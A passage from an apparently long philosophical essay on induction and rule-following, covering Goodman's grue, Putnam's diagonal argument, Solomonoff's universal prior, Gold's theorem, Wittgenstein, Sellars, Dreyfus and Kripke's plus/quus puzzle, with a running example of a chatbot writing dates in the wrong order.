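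Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, made the argument more specific. Many learning programs use Bayesian updating, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis on a list and revises the probabilities as evidence comes in. Deutsch objected that this can only choose among or fine-tune existing guesses, and that somebody must first think of the right one. He also objected to fixed goals. A chess program searches for a win and, unlike a person, can't decide mid-game to play the most interesting move instead. He concluded that anyone who wants to create an AGI must stop defining a testable objective and training the program to meet it.

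The web page *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* discusses his example of people who had only lived in years beginning with 19. They were not surprised when a year began with 20, although all their past experience pointed the other way. A reader replies there that people learn how dates work from parents and teachers, which is also past experience. That is true, but the parents and teachers passed on an explanation of how years are numbered, from which people could predict a year beginning with 20 without having seen one. McCarthy wanted his advice taker to learn in this way, so the example counts only against learning by repetition, not against the possibility of machines learning.

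Another reply is that some programs already do what Popper described. In 2020 the computer scientists Andrew Cropper and Rolf Morel presented one called Popper. It writes a candidate rule, tests it on labelled examples and, if the rule fails, works out which other rules must fail too. For instance, if a rule accepts a case that it should reject, the program also discards every more general rule, since those would accept the case as well. *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (Buchholz, 2022) goes further and argues that falsification is central to the method of machine learning as a whole.

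These programs weaken Deutsch's objection about new guesses. Nobody writes the candidate rules in advance, and a program that composes them in a general-purpose programming language can in principle reach any rule a computer can carry out. They don't answer his objection about goals, because someone else supplies the labels that determine which rules have failed. Followers of Popper also expect more than blind guessing and elimination. Miller (2011), in *Machine Guessing*, compares science to biological evolution but adds that scientists use reason to select among their guesses. In an interview, nav.al's *Deutsch Files III*, Deutsch denied that he or Popper had proved anything about AGI, saying that nobody can prove anything about something they can't define.

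### Goodman's grue

Testing guesses and discarding the failures can still leave a learner with guesses that contradict each other. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented word. Choose a future moment *t*, say the end of 2030. Then:

- A thing is **grue** if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue.
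- A thing is **bleen** if someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is green.

An emerald that a jeweller examined last year is grue because it is green and was examined before *t*. It does not have to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses lead to different predictions about an emerald that a miner first digs up in 2031. It will be green if the first hypothesis is true and blue if the second is.

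Popper's method does not help to choose between them before *t*. Any emerald that refuted one hypothesis before then would also refute the other, and both are equally open to refutation. Defining another word in the same way would make the evidence support red emeralds in 2031. The rule "put the day first until the end of the year" has the same structure, and every correct date the chatbot writes before then supports it. The philosopher Marcus Arvan has since used arguments of this kind against the hope of aligning AI with human values.

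Goodman argued that whether grue is an artificial word depends on which words one starts with. Most people would call it artificial because its definition mentions a time, while green is just a colour. But people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define a green thing as one that is examined before *t* and is grue, or is not examined before *t* and is bleen. They would call green artificial, because its definition would mention a time.

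Until *t*, speakers of the other language can call things grue on sight and be right every time, so a person's ability to see that something is green without knowing the date does not distinguish green from grue. Defining green by the wavelength of light does not help either, since every past measurement of wavelength also fits a grue-like rival. There may well be a real difference between green and grue, but it cannot be found in the examples or in the form of the definitions.

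Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. People project a word when they use it to extend past cases to new ones, such as when they predict that the next emerald will be green. A word is more entrenched the more often people have projected it, or another word that applies to the same things. If two hypotheses conflict but fit the evidence equally well, Goodman's rule is to reject the one with the less entrenched word. People have used "green" in many predictions, both successful and unsuccessful, and "grue" in almost none, so the rule rejects the hypothesis that uses "grue".

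This rule gives the right answer about emeralds because of how people have spoken in the past. If they had always projected "grue", the same rule would favour the prediction that emeralds in 2031 will be blue. Goodman accepted that his rule describes how people make predictions and doesn't prove that the practice will succeed. He thought that justifying an inference could only mean showing that it follows rules that fit the inferences people accept.

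In a perceptron, the choice of inputs partly plays the role of entrenchment. A perceptron can represent grue if it receives both a stone's colour and the date of its examination, but not if it receives only the colour. However, a designer chose those inputs, so this is closer to Popper's built-in similarities than to a history of use.

A language model trained on human writing comes closer to what Goodman had in mind. Its training text records a vast number of the predictions people have made and the words they used to make them. "Green" is common in that text, while "grue" rarely appears outside philosophy. Training could therefore pass human entrenchment on to the model. But the training procedure must already favor some ways of extending patterns in the text over others, and that preference cannot have come from the text. An entrenched rule can also be the wrong one. The chatbot that put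 the month first on Tuesday was following a well-entrenched convention, but the company used a different one.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

One might still hope for a machine with such a good way of choosing among hypotheses that it would eventually discover any pattern. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had tried to define how strongly a given body of evidence confirms a hypothesis. Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, pointed out in 1963 that such a definition would amount to a design for the "cleverest possible" learning machine, and proved that there can be no such machine. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, reconstructs the proof around two requirements:

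1. If the data follow any pattern that a computer could generate, the machine eventually predicts them correctly and goes on doing so.
2. The machine's predictions are themselves computable.

No machine meets both requirements. For any computable predictor of sequences of 0s and 1s, we can construct a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the predictor predicts from the bits before it. The predictor is wrong about every bit, yet a computer can generate the sequence by running the predictor and reversing each answer. The sequence is therefore a computable pattern that the predictor never learns, so the predictor fails the first requirement.

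Suppose the predictor, *T*, always predicts whichever bit has been more common so far, and predicts 0 if there is a tie. The construction begins like this:

| Bits so far | *T* predicts | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which a small child could continue. A better predictor, *T*′, is easy to build. It expects this alternation until the data depart from it, and then does whatever *T* would do. *T*′ learns the alternating sequence and every sequence that *T* learns. But the same construction produces a sequence that defeats *T*′, which is 0, 1 followed by 1, 0, 1, 0 for ever. Someone could improve *T*′ in turn, and so on without end. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot 2020) quotes Putnam's conclusion that for every learning machine there is another that can learn everything it can "and more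 besides".

Belot also shows how rare success is if the sequence need not be computable. Once a predictor has made its last mistake on a sequence, the bits up to that point and the predictor together determine the rest. There are only as many such beginnings as there are whole numbers, but Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are more infinite sequences than whole numbers. So every predictor fails on a larger infinity of sequences than it learns. Belot counts this among the no-free-lunch theorems, according to which no general-purpose method of learning is best everywhere.

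Putnam's diagonal argument rules out a single machine that learns every computable pattern. It does not identify a pattern that no machine can learn, since for each computable sequence, a trivial machine that prints the sequence predicts it perfectly. The argument sets people apart from machines only if people can do what the single machine can't. Putnam thought that scientists could eventually discover any computable pattern, even one in which the prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously.

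Putnam also described a method that he thought would succeed where Carnap's failed. In this method, scientists propose hypotheses over time and at each stage accept the earliest one that fits all the data so far. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, the scientists will eventually accept it and keep it. Sterkenburg replies that this leaves out the hardest part, thinking of the hypotheses. No computer can produce a list that contains every computable pattern and nothing else, because one could apply the diagonal construction to the list itself. If the hypotheses have to come from outside the method, a machine may receive them that way too. The diagonal argument also applies to scientists if human inventiveness is computable, as it would be if people's behaviour follows complete laws of the kind Turing envisaged and a computer can work them out.

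### Solomonoff's universal prior

In 1964, independently of Putnam, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that does learn every computable pattern. It gives some probability to every program that could have produced the data and gives more to shorter programs. Imagine feeding the results of endless coin tosses to a computer as its program. The universal prior of a sequence *x* is the probability that the computer's output will begin with *x*:

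*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−|*p*|)

The sum covers every series of tosses *p* that is just long enough to make the computer print *x*, and |*p*| is the number of tosses in *p*. A 10-bit program adds 1/1,024 to the sum, and a 20-bit program adds about one millionth. Given *x*, the method assigns a probability of *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*) to the next bit being 1, where *x*1 is *x* followed by a 1.

The method succeeds because its total error is limited. Suppose a 20-bit program generates the data. Then *M*(*x*) never falls below 2⁻²⁰, however long *x* becomes. If each bit incurs the penalty used to train language models, −ln of the probability the method gave that bit, the penalties add up to −ln *M*(*x*), so their total never exceeds 20 ln 2. Each time the method gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, the penalty is at least ln 2, so this can happen at most 20 times, even if the sequence goes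 on for ever.

The universal prior turns the grue problem into the problem of choosing a computer. On an ordinary computer, a program that prints "green" for ever is shorter than one that must also specify *t* and switch to "blue", so the prior favours green. On a computer whose basic instructions used grue and bleen, the program for green would be longer. Solomonoff's method works with any universal computer, meaning one that can imitate every other. With enough data the choice makes little difference, but for any finite body of data, somebody could choose a computer that leads to almost any prediction.

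The universal prior escapes Putnam's argument because it violates his second requirement. Calculating *M*(*x*) exactly requires knowing which programs will eventually print *x*. Some programs run for ever without printing anything more, and it follows from Turing's work of 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. A computer can only approximate *M*(*x*) from below, by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding each one's contribution when *x* appears. There is no way to tell at any stage how much is still missing.

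Sterkenburg asks whether this weaker kind of computability might be enough. If anything that one could approximate from below in this way counted as a learning machine, the universal prior would be the best possible one in the sense that its total penalty on any sequence would exceed any rival's by at most a fixed amount.

But a predictor has to give the probability that the next bit is 1, which is the ratio *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*). The approximations to both numbers rise over time, and a rise in the one for *M*(*x*) lowers the ratio. Sterkenburg uses Putnam's construction to prove that no computer can approximate these ratios from below either. If one could, we could build a sequence by writing 0s until the approximation shows that the method gives another 0 a probability above one half, then writing a 1, and repeating the process. Each run of 0s must end, because a method that learns every computable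 pattern would eventually expect another 0 if the run continued. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the method gives the wrong bit a probability above one half infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption that it learns every computable sequence.

The ratios do qualify if the definition of a learning machine is relaxed again to allow predictions that a computer settles on only in the limit, after any finite number of revisions. But the universal prior is then no longer the best machine of its kind, because every predictor in this wider class fails to learn some sequence that is computable in the same weak sense. Sterkenburg shows that the same thing happens at every further level.

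Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) are much more favourable, arguing in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that Solomonoff essentially solved the problem of induction and that his method is a gold standard which practical programs can approximate. The bound on the method's mistakes supports them if the question is what ideal prediction would look like in a computable world. But no program can carry out the method exactly, Putnam's construction applies to any practical approximation, and the assumption that the world is computable still needs the kind of justification Hume asked for.

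### Gold and the value of being corrected

In a 1967 paper, the mathematician E. Mark Gold studied how the kind of examples a learner receives affects what it can learn. He treated a language as a set of strings of symbols. The learner knows which languages are possible and has to identify the right one. At each step it receives a piece of information and makes a guess. In Gold's abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, the learner succeeds if after some finite time "the guesses will all be the same and they will be correct". Under this standard, called identification in the limit, the learner may make any number of mistakes first and need not know when it has stopped making them.

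Gold compared two sources of information. A text presents only strings that belong to the language, each at least once, in any order and with repetitions allowed. An informant presents every possible string and labels each one as belonging to the language or not. Gold proved that no learner can identify a class of languages from texts if the class contains every finite language and at least one infinite language.

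Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, sets out the logic of the proof. Take whole numbers as the strings. Let *L*₁ contain only 1, let *L*₂ contain 1 and 2, and so on, and let *L*∞ contain every positive whole number. An opponent who wants to defeat the learner proceeds as follows:

1. Present 1 again and again until the learner guesses *L*₁. If it never does, it has failed to identify *L*₁.
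2. Then present 2 again and again until it guesses *L*₂. If it never does, it has failed to identify *L*₂, since 1 and 2 have both appeared.
3. Continue with 3, 4 and so on.

If the learner passes every stage, each number has appeared, so the opponent has presented a correct text for *L*∞. But the learner has changed its guess infinitely often, so it has never settled on *L*∞. Either way, the learner fails to identify some language in the class.

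An informant makes this class easy to learn. The learner guesses *L*∞ until the informant rejects a number, and after that it guesses the language that stops just before the smallest number rejected so far. If the language is *L*₅, the informant will eventually reject 6, and the learner will be right from then on.

The same idea works for any class of languages that can be put in a list, provided one can check whether a given string belongs to a given language. The learner always guesses the first language on the list that fits everything it has seen. Each wrong language ahead of the right one disagrees with it about some string, and the informant eventually presents that string. This is Popper's conjecture and refutation, and much the same as the method Putnam recommended to scientists. The method can fail with a text, because a text never contains a counterexample to a guess that is too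 broad. If *L*∞ comes before *L*₅ on the list, a learner that sees only the numbers from 1 to 5 will guess *L*∞ forever.

Gold found that, in his setting, it matters a great deal whether someone tells the learner that a case is wrong. A learner can identify the context-sensitive languages from an informant, a family that includes most of the formal grammars that linguists and programmers use. From a text, it cannot identify even the regular languages, which a device with a fixed, finite memory can check. If an employee shows the chatbot a thousand correct letters, it still cannot rule out a rule that permits those dates and others too. If the employee rejects 3/4, the chatbot can rule out any rule that permits it.

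Johnson corrects several common misreadings of the theorem. Whether a class of languages can be learned depends on how the languages contain one another, not on how complicated each one is. Any single language is trivially learnable, by a learner that always guesses it, and so is an infinite class in which no two languages share a sentence. The theorem covers every possible learner, including those with biases or limited memories, so a preference for simple or cautious guesses cannot make an unlearnable class learnable. Learning becomes possible only if the class is made smaller or the learner gets better information.

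The theorem shows that if children learn from examples alone and meet Gold's standard, the languages they can learn cannot form a class like the one in the proof. Many writers have used it to argue for the stronger claim that children must have inborn knowledge of language, since adults seldom tell them which sentences are ungrammatical. But Gold's standard is strict, because it requires the learner to find exactly the right language from every possible text, even one arranged to mislead, and parents do not usually try to mislead their children.

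A learner that only has to produce correct new examples faces a much easier task. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's texts but changed the goal. After some finite time, the learner must produce only strings that belong to the language and have not yet appeared in the text. As *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) explains, a learner can do this for every class of infinite languages that can be put in a list, though it can identify the language in only a few such classes. Finite languages are excluded, as *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) notes, because the text eventually includes all their strings, leaving no new ones to produce.

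The goal is easier because the learner can choose answers that belong to every language still possible. Suppose it knows that the language consists of all the multiples of some number, and it has seen 12, 24 and 36. The number could be 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. The learner can safely answer 48, which belongs to all six languages. If the number is really 4 but the text continues with multiples of 12 for a long time, the learner can keep writing multiples of 12 without making a mistake or ever writing 8.

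## What it takes to follow a rule or break one: Wittgenstein to Dreyfus, 1953–1972

The learner that writes only multiples of 12 never makes a mistake, even if the language consists of the multiples of 4. Its answers conform to the rule, but it would be odd to say it follows the rule, since nothing it does depends on the number 4. The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what following a rule requires beyond conforming to it. His discussion, which is mainly about people, is in *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953, two years after his death.

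### The pupil who adds 2

Wittgenstein imagines a teacher who has taught a pupil to write series of numbers in response to orders such as "+1" and "+2", and has tested him on numbers up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue the +2 series beyond 1000, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, and the pupil replies, "But I went on in the same way." Going back over the old examples doesn't help, because they all fit what the pupil is doing. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands the order as other people would understand an order to start with steps of 2 and make the steps larger by 2 after each thousand. He compares the case to a person who responds to pointing by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

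The pupil's rule resembles Goodman's grue but raises a different question, which is what makes 1002 the right number to write. Anyone who wonders whether emeralds are green or grue can wait until 2031 and look at a new one, but nothing that happens later will show that the pupil should have written 1002.

The obvious answer is that the teacher meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000. The teacher presumably also meant 1868 to follow 1866 and 100036 to follow 100034, though without having thought of those numbers. The teacher could say that the order meant "write the next but one number after every number", and that every step follows from this. Wittgenstein replies that what follows from that sentence is itself in question. A pupil who misunderstood "+2" could misunderstand "next but one" in the same way.

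Wittgenstein grants that the teacher knew in advance that 1002 comes after 1000. He takes this to mean something like "If anyone had asked me, I would have said 1002", which describes a disposition, or what a person would do in given circumstances. He rejects only the idea that the teacher's mind had somehow already taken every step. He also accepts that a formula can determine its steps. This may mean that people have been trained to work out the same *y* from *y* = *x*² for a given *x*. It may also distinguish formulas like *y* = *x*², which give one value of *y* for each *x*, from those like *y* ≠ *x*², which do not. Neither meaning requires the steps to exist before anybody takes them.

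### The regress of interpretations

Giving the pupil an interpretation of the order would not guarantee that he wrote 1002, because he could misunderstand the interpretation too. In another of Wittgenstein's examples, a pupil copies a printed text by hand, using a table with printed letters in one column and handwritten letters in the other. The teacher expects the pupil to read straight across, but the pupil reads diagonally and writes b for A, c for B and so on. The teacher can draw arrows on the table to show how to read it, but then the pupil has to know how to read the arrows. If the teacher added a key to the arrows, the pupil would have to know how to read that as well.

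The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that nobody can apply a rule without first interpreting it.
2. An interpretation replaces one expression of the rule with another, as "next but one" replaces "+2".
3. The new expression is also open to different interpretations, so applying it requires a further interpretation, and so on without end.
4. Some interpretation will make any act fit the rule, and another will make the same act conflict with it.
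5. So if interpretations alone decided what is correct, no act would either fit a rule or conflict with it.

Wittgenstein presents the last step as a paradox and immediately traces it to a misunderstanding, the supposition in the first step. He concludes that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and that people show this grasp by obeying the rule or going against it in actual cases. Kripke later read the paradox more sceptically. *The Paradox in PU § 201* takes the passage's target to be the idea that understanding always involves interpretation. In *Resolution in §201 of the Philosophical Investigations*, Lane objects that the passage undermines itself and should not be read as opposing any definite theory. Whatever Wittgenstein intended, the regress is a problem for anyone who accepts the first step.

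Wittgenstein argues that custom, rather than interpretation, connects a rule with an act. Training explains why a walker turns at a signpost, but the walker is going by the signpost only if there is an established use of signposts. People can give reasons for what they do only up to a point, after which they say, "This is simply what I do." Because following a rule depends on custom, Wittgenstein thinks nobody can obey a rule "privately". He imagines a man who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation, and who can check his entries only against his own impression that the sensation is the same. Whatever seems right to him will be right, so it makes no sense to call an entry right or wrong.

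On this account, 1004 is wrong because it goes against a practice in which people teach addition, count with it and correct one another. Wittgenstein denies that people therefore decide by agreement what is true. The agreement he means is in how they use language, and they need it before they can disagree about anything. A teacher can still convey the rule by demonstrating, encouraging and rejecting, because the teacher's own understanding goes no deeper than examples and practice can convey. Such teaching is closer to Gold's informant than to his text, since the pupil learns when an attempt is wrong.

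### Does a calculating machine calculate?

Wittgenstein noticed that people talk as if a machine's future movements were already inside it, like objects in a drawer, and forget that its parts may bend, break off or melt. When someone works out from a drawing how a machine will move, the drawing serves as a symbol of one way of moving, and a broken part is irrelevant. Turing's abstract machines, which by definition never break down, are symbols of this kind. An actual machine can depart from the drawing, and whether this counts as a fault depends on how people use the drawing.

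In *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*, Raleigh collects many other remarks on machines. In one, Wittgenstein considers the proposal that a sign's meaning is its effect, as the holes in a pianola roll produce notes. A pianola in bad condition produces hisses and bangs instead. One could say that the meaning is the effect on a pianola in good condition, and that the meaning of an order is its effect on an obedient person. But this requires a criterion of obedience, which the proposal was supposed to supply.

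In another remark, Wittgenstein asks whether a calculating machine calculates. He imagines a machine that came into existence by accident and produces the product of 25 and 20 when an animal walks over its keys. He replies that it is essential to mathematics that its signs are also used "in mufti" (in civilian clothes), meaning outside mathematics. People use 500 to count chairs or coins, but nobody uses the accidental machine's result for anything. A second example shows that being human isn't enough either. A person who might otherwise be "perfectly imbecile" could be trained to detect mistakes in proofs reliably, nodding after each correct step and shaking their head and stopping at a mistake.

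Turing had attended some of Wittgenstein's classes, and Wittgenstein wrote of Turing's machines, "These machines are humans who calculate." In *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the Intelligence of Games*, Lupacchini (2026) thinks the remark captures the core of Turing's 1936 argument for his definition of what is computable. Turing reached this definition by analysing the steps a person takes when calculating on paper. That makes the definition convincing, but it doesn't follow that any device that goes through the same steps is calculating.

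Wittgenstein added that one could express Turing's ideas as games whose rules lead a player to a nonsensical order. A player caught in a circle may receive the order "Go on in the same way", which leaves the player with nothing to do. A card that reads "Do what this card tells you to do" also gives the player nothing to do. Whether an order makes sense therefore depends on both its words and where in the game the player receives it.

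Raleigh concludes that Wittgenstein was open to the possibility of a thinking machine, if its words and actions formed a pattern people could interpret. Wittgenstein wrote that people say something thinks only if it is a human being or is "like one", which doesn't specify how much likeness is enough. Today's chatbots have many of the surroundings that the accidental machine lacks, because people put the dates chatbots give them on letters, turn up on those dates and complain about wrong ones. Someone who holds the conceptual reading will reply that only the people are using the dates.

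### Winch on mistakes

In *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), the British philosopher Peter Winch built a theory of society on Wittgenstein's remarks. Roth (2003), in *Mistakes*, quotes the book's central thesis, that following a rule is "logically inseparable from the notion of making a mistake". If nothing a person did could be incorrect, that person would not be following a rule. Winch added that someone else must in principle be able to discover the mistake. A shipwrecked sailor who keeps a calendar can lose count of the days even if nobody ever finds out, because a visitor who knew the calendar could have noticed. Nobody else could discover a mistake made by the man with the private diary.

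The chatbot's 3/4 passes this test, since anyone at the company can see that it is wrong. But a slow clock also passes, so Winch needed another way to distinguish rule-followers from other things that people can correct. He compared a person who continues the series of whole numbers beyond 100 with a dog that has learned to balance a lump of sugar on its nose until its master gives the word. Both act as they do because of past training. According to Winch, the training has conditioned the dog, while the person knows the right way to go on. The person doesn't have to be able to state the rule. By this standard, a chatbot that accepts false corrections as readily as true ones is like the dog. It is harder to classify a chatbot that accepts only true corrections.

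Roth accepts that where there are rules there can be mistakes, but he argues that there can also be mistakes without rules. He describes a contestant on a television dating show who tries to impress his date and fails. The contestant has made a mistake, although no rule lays down what will impress people. Samuel's checkers program made much the same kind of mistake when it misjudged a position, whether or not it was following a rule. So even if machines can't follow rules, it doesn't immediately follow that they can't make mistakes. However, the contestant failed at something he was trying to do himself, while the program is judged by Samuel's aim.

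Roth's main objection is that Winch, and later the sociologist David Bloor, cannot explain what a mismatch between a rule and what happens would be. Suppose everybody at the employee's company gradually starts putting the month first. Either they are all breaking the company's rule or the company has a new one. They can't all be breaking the rule if it is simply whatever the staff do, and if it is something more than that, Winch has to explain what. Roth notes that Winch has particular trouble with people who decide that a whole practice of their own was mistaken, such as someone who loses a religious faith and now thinks it false.

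Winch's defenders can point out that a practice includes how people treat corrections. If somebody finds the old style guide and the staff say they have been getting dates wrong, the old rule was still in force. This settles many ordinary cases, but the staff might just as easily not care, and their past reactions are another finite set of examples consistent with different rules.

### Sellars and pattern-governed behaviour

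The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars started from another regress in "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954). If learning a language means learning to obey its rules, the learner must first understand the rules. But rules are sentences, so the learner must already know a language to understand them, and must have learned that language by obeying its rules. Then nobody could ever learn a first language. One could say instead that speakers merely conform to the rules, but then their conformity would be an accident.

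Sellars avoided both answers with a middle category, pattern-governed behaviour. It occurs because of a pattern, although whoever produces it is not aiming at the pattern. His example was the dance a bee does to show other bees where to find food. Each turn occurs because it belongs to a dance of a certain form, though the bee doesn't intend to perform a dance of that form. Such dances helped earlier bees to survive, and later bees inherited the tendency to perform them. Sellars later described training in similar terms. Trainers reinforce the responses that fit a pattern and discourage the others, until the learner produces the pattern without intending to.

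This description fits a trained machine well. The perceptron did not consult a rule when it answered + to (2,1), but its answer was no accident, because it had its weights as a result of earlier ones failing to match the labels. The chatbot wrote 3/4 because many people put the month first and training had adjusted its weights to predict what people write. A falling stone fits the law of gravity, but nothing has selected its behaviour for fitting. The argument that a machine can't be obeying a rule, so its behaviour must be like the stone's, leaves out pattern-governed behaviour. Such behaviour can also go wrong in a limited sense. A bee that dances in the wrong direction fails to do what the dance is for, even though it intended nothing.

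Sellars thought that speaking a language takes more than this. The adults who train a child know the rules and act on them when they decide what to encourage, and the child eventually learns to do the same. Rule-following therefore starts with pattern-governed behaviour, but a machine that exhibits such behaviour may not yet be following rules.

Another problem is which pattern governs the behaviour. The labels the perceptron received can explain its answers, but they fit many patterns, which give different answers for new cases such as (4,5). The category explains why behaviour fits the examples so far, but not what would count as continuing correctly.

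### Dreyfus's argument against AI

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned the regress of rules into an argument about computers. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attacked the assumption that formal rules can express all orderly behaviour and that a computer can use those rules to reproduce it. His example was a cyclist, who keeps from falling by shifting weight. A physicist can describe the successful ride with a rule: steer along a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. But the cyclist doesn't follow this rule consciously or, as far as anyone knows, unconsciously.

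According to Dreyfus, a system that relies on rules needs further rules to recognise when each one applies. A knife means one thing in a kitchen, another in an operating theatre and another in a fight, so a program must identify the setting before it can apply its rules about knives. But it can identify the setting only from other objects, whose significance depends on a wider setting. People avoid this regress because they are already in a situation, which they carry over from the moment before and update as things happen.

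Dreyfus used an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor to show why it is hard to program a machine to pick out the relevant facts. A man betting on a horse race reads in the obituaries that a jockey's mother died yesterday, so he bets against the favourite. A programmer could store the fact that people often do less than their best after a bereavement, but could not link it in advance to horse racing and every other matter it might affect. A program that checks every fact for relevance will never finish, and one that excludes some facts beforehand will sometimes miss the one that matters. The man doesn't search his knowledge this way, because his concern to pick a winner already makes him notice such dangers.

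Dreyfus also answered Turing, who had said that people might have complete laws of behaviour even if they lack complete rules of conduct. Dreyfus granted that human bodies obey physical laws and that a digital computer could in principle simulate a nervous system by solving the equations. But such a computer would be processing facts about chemicals and currents, while AI researchers wanted programs that reasoned about things like horses and jockeys. Physical laws are no reason to expect complete rules for that kind of reasoning. This is a fair reply to an argument from physics to AI, but because Dreyfus granted that the simulation is possible in principle, his conclusion is narrower than the title of his book suggests.

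Dreyfus came closest to the question of learning from mistakes when he discussed odd uses of language. In a conversation about promising authors, people understand "The idea is in the pen" at once, although an idea cannot literally be inside a pen. He thought a machine had only two options. It could have rules for every such case built in, including rules for how to break rules, or it could "fail first" and revise its rules when someone gave it the right answer. He dismissed the second option because machines would then always lag behind people.

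This argument grants that a machine could revise its rules after a mistake, but assumes that each revision helps only with the kind of case that prompted it. When Samuel's program changed its weights after misjudging one position, the scores of positions it had never encountered changed too. If corrections carry over to new cases in this way, a machine doesn't have to fail at every new usage before it can handle it. People also sometimes fail at a new usage first. How well a machine's corrections carry over has to be tested by experiment.

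### Explicit rules and training on examples

A computer can carry out instructions despite the regress because, as Dreyfus acknowledged, its circuits respond to them directly and need no further rule. The regress becomes a problem when the instructions are supposed to capture what people know about everyday life. McCarthy's advice taker would have faced this problem in full, because somebody would have had to supply the facts about jockeys and bereavement and a way of finding them at the right moment. Even there, the argument shows only that the rules can't all depend on further rules. A finite set of rules and facts might still work well enough, and Dreyfus relied heavily on the poor results of the programs of his time to make that seem unlikely.

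A machine trained on examples need not contain any rule about dates or horses. The chatbot has no stored rule such as "put the month first", so it needs no second one specifying when the first applies. Dreyfus did not conclude that people follow the laws governing their nerve cells, so he would need a separate reason to say that the chatbot follows rules because its weights produce answers by arithmetic.

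Dreyfus left room for machines that learn through training. He wrote that people usually pass on everyday skills through examples, and suggested that a child might pick up language as a skill through "innately guided thrashing around". He said the psychology and computing of his day could not settle whether a "child computer" could start with simple responses and gradually learn. He suspected that learning might require a body, and needs that a person discovers only by satisfying them. Those arguments would apply to trained machines too, but they rest on his description of human experience, not on the regress of rules.

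Durt, in *From Calculus to Language Game*, defends a similar suspicion by distinguishing rigid from creative rule-following. Someone who multiplies two numbers follows rules rigidly, while someone who stretches a word to fit a new occasion follows them creatively. Durt argues that creative rule-following draws on an intricate mixture of bodily, mental and cultural abilities. That would explain why programmers found it so hard to write down rules for ordinary conversation. But it doesn't rule out training producing the same flexibility by other means, and current language models can handle "The idea is in the pen".

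Wittgenstein's regress is harder for a trained machine to escape because it concerns what makes an act correct, not how anyone manages to act. A machine that starts adding 4 after 1000 runs as smoothly as one that keeps adding 2, and neither has to interpret anything. Training can explain why a machine continues as it does, but to call 1004 its mistake, we also need a standard that it has violated and a reason to say that the standard belongs to the machine as well as to its trainer.

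## Whether a machine can make a mistake of its own: Kripke's argument and the replies, from 1982

The American philosopher Saul Kripke argued that it is hard to find such a standard even for people. His book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) turns Wittgenstein's remarks about the pupil into a sceptical argument that nothing about a person determines what that person means by a word. Kripke said he was presenting the argument as it had struck him, so it matters little here whether he read Wittgenstein correctly. He applies the argument to calculating machines in a few pages and one long footnote.

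### Plus and quus

Suppose a person has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. Somebody asks for 68 + 57, and the person answers 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5, because the person has always used "+" for a different operation, quus:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

| Question | Answer if "+" means plus | Answer if "+" means quus |
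|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 55 + 56 | 111 | 111 |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 |

The sceptic accepts the arithmetic. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, 125 is the sum of 68 and 57 whatever anybody means by "+". The sceptic questions whether this person's "+" stood for addition. If it stood for quus, answering 125 was a mistake.

Kripke agreed that the sceptic's suggestion is crazy, but if it is false, some fact must make it false. The person's past answers can't be that fact, because they fit both operations. The person may remember an instruction, such as to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. The sceptic will say that by "count" the person meant "quount", which gives a different result for large heaps, so Wittgenstein's regress of interpretations arises again.

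According to Kripke, an answer to the sceptic must meet two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls extensionality and normativity. Extensionality requires a fact that picks out plus and excludes quus and every similar rival. Normativity requires that the fact also show why the person is justified in answering 125 and is not just guessing.

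Philosophers disagree about how much normativity requires, though nearly all accept that meaning makes some uses of a word correct and others incorrect. Kripke seems to have wanted more, since he wrote that the relation between meaning and future action is "normative, not descriptive". Many readers take him to hold that someone who means plus ought to answer 125. Critics such as Anandi Hattiangadi deny that meaning creates obligations. A parent who answers 5 to tease a child has given an incorrect answer and still means plus, and it is hard to see what duty the parent has broken. If the critics are right, a machine can make mistakes as long as some fact determines which of its outputs are correct. Kripke's defenders would add that there must be something the machine ought to do.

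Hume's problem is different because it concerns what people may predict, and eating the next loaf settles whether it nourishes. Kripke's sceptic grants the person a perfect memory and complete knowledge of their own mind and behaviour, and still finds nothing that makes "+" mean plus. Even a list of every date the chatbot will ever write would leave Kripke's question open, because the list would not show which dates were mistakes. Not everyone accepts this contrast. Hannah Ginsborg, for example, takes Kripke's sceptic to be asking about knowledge too.

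### Four replies to the sceptic

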